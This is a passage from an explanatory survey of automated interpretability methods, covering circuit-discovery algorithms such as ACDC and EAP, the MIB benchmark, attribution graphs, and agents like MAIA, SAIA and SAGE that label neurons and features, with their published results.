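Suppose a model's output is the larger of two signals, A and B. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. ACDC tests A first. The output is max(0, 1) = 1, the same as before, so ACDC removes A permanently. It then tests B. With A gone, the output falls to max(0, 0) = 0, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A.

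Either circuit passes the faithfulness test, because one signal is enough to produce the right output. But a researcher who saw only the edge for B would expect cutting it to stop the behaviour, when in the full model cutting it has no effect.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this structure, called an *OR gate*, and ACDC did keep one input and drop the other. EAP does worse because it can miss both. For inputs A and B that are each 0 or 1, a network can compute OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). This function is flat when both inputs are 1, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero. EAP-IG does better on this gate because it changes both signals together. The slope is 1 at two of the five blends (0.2 and 0.4) and zero at the rest, so each edge gets an average score of size 0.4.

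Search order also matters in real models. On a task of completing repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they visited the heads in each layer from lowest to highest number instead of the reverse.

A person who removed A and saw no effect might suspect a backup and try removing A and B together. ACDC cannot add that test partway through, and testing every combination in advance isn't practical, since 32,000 edges form about 500 million pairs. But a fixed procedure can find both edges if its designer anticipates the problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse search, which starts from the corrupted prompt and restores clean signals one at a time. Restoring A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring B alone, so the search finds both. Restoring single edges fails when the output needs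 both A *and* B, but removing single edges works in that case. Comparing the two searches shows which edges back each other up and which depend on each other.

GPT-2 small contains backups of this kind. In the IOI circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers patch these heads, others take over. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patching each group. The main name movers had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so a ranking by these scores would put the backups first. The researchers then patched many different sets of heads while holding some later heads at their normal values to stop them compensating. The main heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Their search algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to patch, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Its designers still had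 to recognise that backups were a problem and build the remedy into the procedure.

### Choices the algorithm leaves to people

Automating the patching leaves at least five decisions to the researcher. The examples in the table come from the experiments of Conmy and colleagues.

| Decision | How it affected the result |
|---|---|
| Task | The IOI search used 50 prompts from a single sentence template, so it tested a narrow version of the behaviour. |
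| Prompt pairs | In two tiny models with known circuits, ACDC missed components that depend only on a token's position unless the corrupted prompts scrambled the positions too. |
| Metric | Some IOI heads lower the right name's score. ACDC found them with KL divergence at a very low threshold, but never with the difference between the names' scores. |
| Threshold | For a model that completes Python documentation, τ = 0.095 gave 34 edges and τ = 0.005 gave 258. |
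| Size of the units | One head in the same model does two jobs at different token positions, and a graph of whole heads can't separate them. |

The choice of prompt pairs also determines which behavior the circuit explains. Conmy and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompts by replacing all the names. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John", so "Mary" remained in the corrupted prompt. Replacing a signal that carries only the name "Mary" would have an effect in the first case but not in the second, where the signal is the same in both prompts. A program could try many settings for all five decisions, but someone would still have to decide which resulting circuit answered the question.

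### Why the graph has no meanings

One research team used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The resulting graph showed a path from the name, through heads 4.3 and 6.0 (the numbers give the layer and the head), to an MLP layer at the word "is", and then through heads 10.9 and 9.7 to the output. To find out what these heads do, the researchers checked which tokens each one attends to in an ordinary run. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name, and heads 10.9 and 9.7 attend to "is". The model therefore seems to gather information about the name at "is" and read it from there when it predicts the pronoun.

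ACDC couldn't have supplied that account because each of its tests produces a single number, the change in the model's predictions. An edge that carries a name and an edge that carries a position in the sentence can have the same effect on that number. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC tests only hypotheses in which a path either matters or doesn't. The agents of Haklay and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues try to explain what the parts do, but in circuits that someone has already located.

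### The best methods on a common benchmark

Since 2025, researchers have compared methods for locating circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and MIB plots their faithfulness against size. The two scores are CPR, the area under this curve (higher is better), and CMD, the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

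*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. The table compares two entries with two standard methods on hidden test data.

| Method | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 | CPR, multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
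| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrapping with integer programming | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to prune. The bootstrapping method recalculates EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and discards edges whose effect switches between helpful and harmful. It then selects from the remaining edges as a set instead of taking those with the highest scores.

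On CMD, where lower is better, the simple tasks leave little room for improvement, since random circuits score about 0.75 and several methods score 0.03 or less on IOI. The task of answering hard science questions is more demanding, and in Llama-3.1 EAP scored 0.18 on it and EAP-IG scored 0.22.

A CPR above 1 needs more caution. The ensemble's 2.43 means its circuits favoured the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out components such as the heads that lower the right name's score. Leaving them out may be useful to someone who wants better performance, but it makes the circuit a worse description of the model.

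The newest comparison has this problem too. *Matryoshka attribution* introduced MAttr, which learns its attribution scores, and tested it on MIB in September 2026. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that JuntaLearner beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD. MAttr was still ahead on CPR, and they attributed this lead mostly to overshooting the original model's performance. JuntaLearner also did better on two new scores. *Kill* measures how much performance the model loses when only the circuit is patched, and *net* subtracts the resulting damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner's designers proposed both scores, so independent tests would make the result more convincing.

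A good MIB score doesn't prove that a method has found *the* circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two attribution methods on ten tasks in each of two models. Of all the edges in either method's top 200, only 42% on average were in both. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but several different subgraphs could still carry out the same behaviour.

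### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use features as nodes, which brings locating a circuit closer to explaining it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build a "replacement model" in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Like an SAE, the transcoder breaks the model's activity down into features. For a single prompt, software computes how strongly each active feature directly affects the others and the output. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version, automates this and displays the graph for a person to annotate.

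The pipelines that Neuronpedia and others run can label features, so these nodes are easier to read than "head 4.3". But a graph may contain hundreds of them, and several may represent nearly the same thing. Someone has to sort them into *supernodes*, groups of features that correspond to similar concepts. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

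That paper automates the sorting by giving the feature descriptions to GPT-5 mini and asking it to group them. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. The authors tested the method on questions about capitals that require an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first identify Texas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The groups also received automated scores as high as those for groups made by people. These results are good evidence for the grouping, but they come from a task where the authors knew in advance which concept to look for.

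*ADAG* (2026) uses the explain-and-simulate method on supernodes, but shows the explainer which tokens affected each supernode instead of the usual top-activating examples. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by their responses to specially written prompts, after a person has checked the list of concepts. The paper had not yet confirmed these groups with steering or ablation. Grouping and labeling can therefore become fixed stages too, but any mistakes in the feature descriptions carry over into the account of the circuit.

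### Should locating and explaining happen together?

Most of these methods find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Zheng, He and colleagues argue in *S³martCirc* (forthcoming, 2027) that the two steps depend on each other. A component matters to a task because of what it does, and its role is defined by what it contributes to the task. Knowing its role is therefore evidence that it belongs in the circuit, and knowing that it belongs narrows down its possible roles.

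Their system gives each attention head and each neuron three adjustable numbers: the probability that it is unimportant, that it is a *passthrough* node, and that it is a *functional* node. A passthrough node moves information along with little change, while a functional node transforms it. Training begins by looking only for important nodes. It masks the others and adjusts the probabilities so that the remaining circuit matches the full model's predictions and gives the right answers. It then alternates this step with a second one that assigns roles, using

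FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

X is the node's input, Y is its output, and Sim lists the similarity of each pair of tokens. If these similarities hardly change from X to Y, FI is small and the node counts as passthrough. The training objective favours the functional role when FI is above 1.

Zheng and colleagues tested the circuits by disabling them and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. Activation patching was usually the strongest rival.

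| Model and task | S³martCirc: nodes | Accuracy lost | Activation patching: nodes | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, acronyms | 60 | 97.5% | 35 | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 76 | 96.0% | 39 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, acronyms | 47 | 57.3% | none found | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 35 | 69.0% | 13 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, acronyms | 12 | 100% | 32 | 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, IOI | 16 | 100% | 12 | 33.0% |

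S³martCirc found nodes that the models need. Its circuits were larger in most of these comparisons, which makes the margins hard to judge, but size alone can't explain the result because disabling similar numbers of random nodes didn't reduce accuracy. All these tests remove the circuit, and the bigger gap in the evidence is that none checks whether the circuit can do the task by itself or whether removing it also ruins unrelated tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced their net score because a large loss may mean only that a method has found general-purpose components.

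The best support for joint training comes from changing the order of its two steps, locating nodes and assigning roles. When Zheng and colleagues alternated the steps, the accuracy loss on acronyms was 97.5%. It fell to 4.3% when they finished locating nodes before assigning roles, and to about 42% when they assigned roles first. Alternating clearly works better in this system. But activation patching, which uses no information about roles, still reached 54.7%, so the 4.3% result doesn't show that locating a circuit first is a bad strategy in general.

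It is also unclear whether the roles themselves cause the improvement. The second step's training loss falls whenever either role becomes more probable, so it favors keeping nodes the system has already selected, whether or not their roles are right. Repeating the experiment with shuffled roles would help separate the two effects. The role measure is especially crude for single neurons, because a neuron outputs one number per token and the similarity calculation uses only that number's sign.

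S³martCirc's agreement with human work is modest. On IOI, it recovered about as much of the known circuit as activation patching did. On acronyms, it found four of the eight known heads. Its two roles are also too broad to explain a circuit. Name movers and the heads that work against them both count as functional, although name movers raise the right name's score and the opposing heads lower it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are deliberately coarse and can't replace detailed manual analysis.

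The coarse roles don't capture when a head does two jobs. Earlier researchers designed separate interventions to isolate the jobs of two acronym heads, 8.11 and 10.10, and found that each can either pass letters along or promote the right letter in the output. S³martCirc gives each head the role that dominates across many prompts, so it labeled 8.11 passthrough and 10.10 functional.

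## What does an open-ended agent such as MAIA do differently?

MAIA, an open-ended agent that a group at MIT built for image models, can design a new test in response to a surprising result, which neither ACDC nor OpenAI's labeling pipeline can do. The group had tried the idea a year earlier on an easier problem with known answers.

### A forerunner with one tool

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of neural networks. A thousand take numbers, a thousand take strings of letters, and 275 take words. Some word functions, called *entities*, behave like a neuron that responds to one hidden concept, returning a value near 1 for related words and near 0 for others. Others, called *relations*, turn one word into another, such as a country into its capital. A relation may have an exception, such as returning "undefined"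 for every country in South America.

The agent is an ordinary language model whose only available action is to run the function on inputs it chooses. In one run, the agent was GPT-4 and the hidden concept was road transport.

| Words GPT-4 tried | Result | What GPT-4 did next |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98, the rest near 0 | Tried a wider mix of words |
| love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41, the rest near 0 | Guessed "transportation" and tried other vehicles |
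| train, bus, boat and five unrelated words | bus 0.98, train 0.13, the rest near 0 | Narrowed the guess to ground transport |
| motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54, the rest near 0 | Stopped and wrote its answer |

GPT-4 had no reason to try a helicopter until the third experiment had separated buses from boats. It chose new words based on earlier results, whereas a fixed word list might have included a helicopter by luck. Its final answer, "ground transportation vehicles", is still too broad, because trains run on the ground and "train" scored only 0.13. OpenAI's pipeline makes the same kind of error when it labels a Thursday neuron "days of the week", but it does so for lack of evidence. GPT-4 had the evidence and didn't follow it up.

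In a second, similar failure, GPT-4 ran good experiments but misread the results. The function stayed at 9.7, dropped steeply around x = 6, and then stayed at 0.7. GPT-4 first tried widely spaced numbers, saw that the drop lay somewhere between −50 and 50, and then tested every whole number in that range. The function returned 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but GPT-4 wrote that the drop came between −6 and 0.

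GPT-4 failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions in the benchmark. Its code was close enough to the true function for 33% of the numeric functions, and matched 23% of the string functions exactly on ten test inputs. For the word functions, a separate language model read each description and picked which of three examples belonged to the function, so guessing would score 0.33.

Schwettmann and colleagues also gave the same language models ten ready-made examples for each function, two related to it and eight unrelated. In one condition the model wrote a description straight away, while in another it could go on to run its own experiments.

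| Backbone | Functions | Agent without examples | Examples, one pass | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | Entities | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | Relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | Entities | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-70b | Relations | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 did much worse on entities as a free agent than in a single pass over ten examples. The agent tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't activate a function that responds only to arachnids or only to *The New York Times*. If one word in 200 activates a function, 25 random words will all fail to activate it 88% of the time. Starting with two related examples solves this problem, and GPT-4 then gained nothing on entities from further experiments.

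It did improve on relations, from 0.74 to 0.92. A likely reason is that these functions can have exceptions. If a country-to-capital function fails for South American countries, ten examples may well include none of them, but an agent that has worked out the rule can search for inputs where it fails. The backbone model also has to be good enough to make use of the freedom to experiment. Llama-2 often made up the function's outputs instead of running it, and averaged 1.4 experiments per function compared with GPT-4's 4.1.

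### MAIA's two classes

MAIA applies the same loop to image models and adds more tools, including one that supplies starting examples. Its backbone, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), receives a question, such as what a particular neuron responds to, and documentation for two Python classes.

The *System* class wraps the component under study. To study a neuron, MAIA creates a System object by giving the neuron's number, its layer and the name of the model. It can then pass in a list of images and get back the neuron's highest activation on each one, plus a copy of each image with everything except the activating region darkened. The component does not have to be a neuron. To look for biases in an image classifier, the designers wrapped the classifier's score for a single category and gave MAIA a different question to answer.

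The *Tools* class contains the experiments.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | Finds the 15 images in a standard collection, ImageNet, that activate the neuron most |
| `text2image` | Generates images from written prompts, using Stable Diffusion |
| `edit_images` | Changes an image according to a written instruction, using InstructPix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | Has a new instance of GPT-4V describe the highlighted region of each image |
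| `summarize_images` | Has a new instance of GPT-4V say what a group of images has in common |
| `log_experiment` | Saves the results that MAIA wants to keep |

At each turn, MAIA lists its current hypotheses and writes a short program that calls these tools. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the images and activations. Since the program can be any Python code, one experiment can generate a dog in five settings, swap the dog for a lion in each, and measure the neuron on all ten images. MAIA often starts with the dataset exemplars, but it doesn't have to.

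The two description tools are meant to limit confirmation bias. They use a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to earlier experiments or MAIA's current hypothesis, so its descriptions are less likely to be biased toward that hypothesis. MAIA can use results in later experiments only if it logs them.

The designers still steer the investigation. In the prompt, they tell MAIA to test all its hypotheses, use a variety of tools, and revise its hypotheses only when new images activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did. When activations stay below a threshold, the log can also include a reminder to keep experimenting.

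None of MAIA's tools changes the subject model. MAIA can show that replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt stops a neuron from activating, which is causal evidence about what activates the neuron. But it can't ablate the neuron or patch its activation, so it can't find out how the rest of the network uses that activation. Huang and colleagues' objection to OpenAI's labels therefore also applies to MAIA's.

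### Following one neuron

To test MAIA on known answers, its designers built synthetic neurons from an object detector. One of them responds to dogs, but only when there is also a leash in the picture. An imagined investigation of this neuron shows how the tools fit together:

1. MAIA requests the dataset exemplars. All fifteen images show dogs, with the dog highlighted, so the first hypothesis is "dogs".
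2. It generates a dog asleep on a sofa, a dog on a beach and a dog out for a walk on a pavement. Only the third activates the neuron. "Dogs" is therefore too broad, and the difference could be the pavement, the walking or the leash.
3. It edits the third image twice, replacing the pavement with grass and then the leash with a ribbon. The activation survives the first edit and disappears after the second.
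4. It replaces the dog with a cat and keeps the leash. The neuron stays inactive, so MAIA writes "dogs on leashes".

A one-shot labeler has to write its explanation after step 1. It could still notice the leashes, but the highlighting makes them harder to see because the detector marks the dog and darkens the rest of the picture. MAIA's own description tools also concentrate on the highlighted region, but the generated images expose the mistake.

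The edits in step 3 depend on the results of step 2. A programmer could easily script a leash test, but would first have to know that leashes were worth testing. If the beach dog had also activated the neuron, MAIA would have had no reason to edit the pavement.

### Tests against MILAN and human experts

MAIA's designers compared it with MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022), a captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons in image models. MILAN labels each neuron in one pass from its top-activating images. The comparison covered 100 neurons in each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which matches pictures to text. Eight interpretability researchers also labeled a quarter of the neurons by writing their own programs with MAIA's tools. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron and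 as many as 39 for the hardest.

To score the labels, GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate each neuron if a label was right and for images that should have no effect. A second instance of GPT-4 matched each label with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator made pictures from these prompts, and software measured the neuron's activation on them. If a label is good, the neuron should activate much more strongly on the best-fitting images than on the worst-fitting ones.

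The table gives the average gap. The first three rows average the layer-by-layer results, weighted by the number of neurons tested in each layer, because the published overall averages for DINO don't match its layer figures. The last three rows come from an experiment in which the designers changed MAIA's tools.

| Source of the label | Neurons | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | All | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
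| MAIA | All | 2.17 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| Human experts | A quarter | 2.69 | 3.30 | 1.42 |
| MAIA, dataset exemplars only | A quarter | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| MAIA, with Stable Diffusion images | A quarter | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.87 |
| MAIA, with DALL-E 3 images | A quarter | 3.11 | 2.15 | 2.44 |

MAIA's labels were better than MILAN's in all three models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes MAIA's labels as comparable to the experts' in many cases. This holds for CLIP, but the experts did clearly better in ResNet and DINO.

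Most of MAIA's advantage over MILAN came from later layers. In the last group of ResNet layers, images chosen to fit MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN's. In the first layer, the figures were 7.28 and 7.23. Neurons in the early layers of image models typically respond to edges, colours and textures, which are harder to isolate by asking for a picture of something.

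The 85 synthetic neurons allowed a more direct test because their true labels were known. About half respond to one concept, such as stripes. The others respond to either of two concepts, or to one only when another is present. Crowd workers compared two candidate labels with the true label and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to a human expert's in 53%.

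The second figure is weak evidence that MAIA is as good as an expert. The experts labeled only about twenty of these neurons, so a 53–47 split is close to a draw. On those neurons, judges preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83% of trials, a wider margin than MAIA achieved over the full set. Synthetic neurons are also easier to name than many real ones, because the detector behind them recognizes objects that people have words for. It can't imitate a neuron that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tires.

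### The loop or the backbone?

These results don't show that MAIA's advantage came from its experiments. MILAN is a small captioning model from 2022, and GPT-4V, the model MAIA uses, is much better at describing pictures. If both were given the same fifteen images and wrote one label each, GPT-4V would probably still write the better one.

The exemplars-only version of MAIA is a better comparison because it still uses GPT-4V but can't make new images. In ResNet and DINO, this version had a gap 0.4 to 0.5 larger than MILAN's. Generating images added only another 0.24 and 0.36 on the same neurons. These comparisons are rough because MILAN's figures cover four times as many neurons, but they suggest that more than half of MAIA's lead in those two models came from a better backbone.

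The result for CLIP was the opposite. The exemplars-only version scored 0.44, well below MILAN, and the version with generated images scored 1.87. The published results don't explain the difference. The strongest ImageNet examples for these CLIP neurons may be misleading, so looking at them more carefully wouldn't help.

Image quality also had a large effect. Switching from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, raised the gap by 0.88 in ResNet and 0.57 in CLIP, and left DINO about the same. In ResNet, this gain was larger than the gain from adding a generator in the first place.

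Even the exemplars-only comparison tests only whether new images help, not whether MAIA has to choose them one experiment at a time. Testing that would require a version in which GPT-4V writes all its test prompts at once, sees all the results, and then labels the neuron. The MAIA paper doesn't include such a version. The FIND experiments come closer in one respect, because they kept the backbone model and the starting examples the same and varied whether the model could experiment. Being able to experiment helped GPT-4 with functions that can have exceptions but made no difference for functions with a hidden concept.

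### Neurons that rely on the background

The designers also tried to apply MAIA's judgments. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of four dog breeds, usually showing each breed against its own kind of background. The test pictures changed the pairings, so a classifier that had learned to recognize snow instead of the breed would fail. The original classifier got 73.1% of the test pictures right.

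ℓ₁ regularisation, a standard statistical method, first selected the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. MAIA then investigated each one and decided whether it was *selective* (active for a single breed in any setting) or *spurious*. It usually tried all four breeds in different scenes, and if the dataset exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the background mattered. It kept 22 neurons, and the designers trained a simple classifier on those alone.

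| Neurons used | Data used to choose or weight them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | Original training | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by ℓ₁ | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen by ℓ₁ | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | Unbalanced | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Unbalanced | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by ℓ₁ | Balanced | 86.5% |

The two control groups of 22 neurons show that MAIA's improvement didn't come from using fewer neurons. The neurons MAIA chose gave a test accuracy within three points of a method that had access to balanced data, in which breed and background were no longer linked. This result is stronger evidence than a label score because test accuracy doesn't depend on another language model's evaluation.

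The dog-breed experiment is weaker evidence for an open-ended loop. MAIA's instructions listed the four breeds and the five environments in the data (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow). They left out which breed went with which background, but defined a neuron as spurious if it depended on anything other than the dog. With that information, a programmer could write a fixed pipeline that generates images of all twenty combinations of breed and environment and applies the same rule to each neuron. The published experiments don't include such a pipeline. MAIA's flexibility would be more useful if nobody knew in advance that backgrounds were the problem.

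### How MAIA fails

MAIA sometimes settles on an explanation too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any dataset exemplar. It then stopped and wrote a label specific to that picture, without checking whether the neuron had a more general preference. The designers call this confirmation bias and also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples.

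The instructions may make this failure more likely. If MAIA is told to revise its hypotheses only when activations rise, a hypothesis based on one image with a very high activation is hard to overturn, because most later images will score lower, even though those lower scores could show that the label is too narrow. The designers didn't test the effect of this instruction, so the connection is a guess.

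The image tools also cause errors. Stable Diffusion can give a requested property to the wrong object, and InstructPix2Pix has trouble with unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. InstructPix2Pix also handles "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt" better than "remove the bow tie", so MAIA's prompt includes an instruction to phrase edits as replacements. If an edit fails to remove the leash in the earlier example, the neuron stays active, and MAIA may conclude that leashes don't matter even though it never tested the image without one. MAIA can catch the failure by looking at the edited image, but it doesn't always do so.

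For these reasons, the designers recommend that a person supervise MAIA. They also point out that a model may still be biased even when MAIA finds no bias. An open-ended agent has no required list of inputs to test, so it might never have tried an image that would reveal the bias.

### A second opinion before stopping

Several of MAIA's designers went on to build SAIA, in which the decision to stop depends less on the agent's confidence. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) applies SAIA to a narrower question than MAIA's, which is what details of a picture a classifier relies on when it recognises something.

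SAIA begins with a MAIA-style investigation. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. Software generates the pictures and runs the classifier on them. If the average scores of the two groups aren't far enough apart, SAIA receives the results and investigates again. It runs for at most ten rounds but usually finishes in two to four.

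In one example, SAIA first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The check showed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so the next round started from that idea. The model chooses the experiments in SAIA's open inner loop, and a formula in the fixed outer loop determines whether the answer is good enough.

Li and colleagues also removed some of the restrictions in MAIA's software, so SAIA can write several blocks of code in one experiment, reuse variables from earlier experiments and display results in any format. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave a MAIA-style agent the same backbone and tools, leaving out only the self-check.

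They tested both on 130 classifiers with known, deliberately added dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of a one-shot labeler, the MAIA-style agent, or even the best of ten MAIA-style runs, so more attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

The final score favours SAIA, however, because it uses ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, which is nearly the same test SAIA uses to decide when to stop. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared the conclusions with the true dependencies. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's conclusions over each rival's in about 60% of cases, a modest advantage.

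The difference was larger on ten classifiers with two dependencies each. Five required both properties, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both in four of these five, and the MAIA-style agent in none. SAIA's check helped because its low-scoring pictures could include one property without the other. The other five classifiers accepted either property. SAIA found both in only one of these, and the MAIA-style agent in none. Li and colleagues think that the agents stop once they find one sufficient property, even though they are free to run more experiments. ACDC has the same difficulty with an OR gate. Li and colleagues suggest adding a set structure that makes the agent look for further dependencies.

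The backbone model's learned associations also affect the results. An open-ended agent can test any hypothesis it generates, but it generates familiar ones first. SAIA did less well on classifiers with dependencies that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. More rounds improved these results but didn't close the gap.

### Choosing what to investigate

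Li and colleagues report that a ten-round investigation costs about $3 and that each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. Even at two ten-minute rounds per feature, a single machine would need more than seven months to investigate an SAE dictionary of 16,000 features.

A newer approach uses an algorithm to choose which features an agent should examine. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds classifiers that predict from a small set of SAE features. Its algorithm compares the classifier with a more accurate "teacher" model, finds the inputs where the two disagree most, and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference. It repeats this until adding features no longer helps. Stammer and colleagues consider MAIA-style naming too resource-intensive for a full dictionary but practical for the few dozen features the algorithm selects.

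A person is still meant to check the names. A name can accurately describe a feature that the classifier should not use, such as the ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion. Someone who knows the subject can spot such a feature in a list of a few dozen names.

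## Do labels improve when a model writes its own tests?

MAIA and SAIA need a new picture for almost every test, but a test for a language model is only a sentence, which another language model can write in seconds. Two staged loops use such sentences to correct the labels of SAE features. Han and colleagues released SAGE in November 2025, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando released the FeatureExplainer in May 2026 as part of the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Both loops target labels that are too broad, such as "days of the week" for the Thursday neuron.

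### How SAGE tests a label

GPT-5 does all the reasoning in SAGE. For the four starting explanations, Han and colleagues instruct it to make precise claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" instead of "English words", and to include at least one claim about what will not activate the feature.

After each test text, GPT-5 compares the feature's activation with what the explanation predicted and chooses one of four outcomes:

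- *Accept.* The text activated the feature strongly, as predicted. SAGE keeps the explanation and stops testing it.
- *Reject.* Repeated tests have failed, so SAGE drops the explanation.
- *Refine.* The activation matched only in part. GPT-5 rewrites the explanation and writes a new text for it.
- *Refute.* The result contradicted the prediction. Despite the name, SAGE keeps the explanation for now, and GPT-5 writes a different text to find out why the expected activation didn't occur.

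The refute outcome is useful because a test can fail even if the explanation is right. For example, a sentence meant to be a formal technical discussion may not be formal enough.

GPT-5 receives all earlier texts and activations when it writes the next test. When the loop ends, it reviews the evidence and can request two or three more tests of any explanation that needs them. It must finish after three reviews. It then combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

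### "Can't" but not "won't"

Neuronpedia labeled a feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b "English negative contractions". SAGE found that this label was too broad through its second test, which contained "won't", and its tenth, which contained "don't". SAGE's final description limits the feature to the "'t" after "can".

Han and colleagues describe other cases that follow the same pattern. A label about land-based habitats, animals and planets became a description of the word "terrestrial" and its fragment "restrial". A label about Java exceptions became the string "IllegalArgument". In both cases the one-shot explainer named a topic, while the feature responded to a string that often appears with it. Testing a sentence that has the topic without the string can separate the two, which top-activating examples can't do.

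The greater precision can make a description hard to read. For example, SAGE describes one feature as an "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic)" and then ranks the vowels that may come before the m.

### SAGE's scores

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia, both written by GPT-5. They used ten randomly chosen features in each of four layers of three models. Each cell lists the one-shot score first and SAGE's second.

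| Layer | GPT-OSS-20b, generative | GPT-OSS-20b, predictive | Qwen3-4b, generative | Qwen3-4b, predictive | Gemma-2-2b, generative | Gemma-2-2b, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
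| 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

For generative accuracy, a sentence written from the description counts as a success if its highest activation is more than half the maximum in the ten original examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations.

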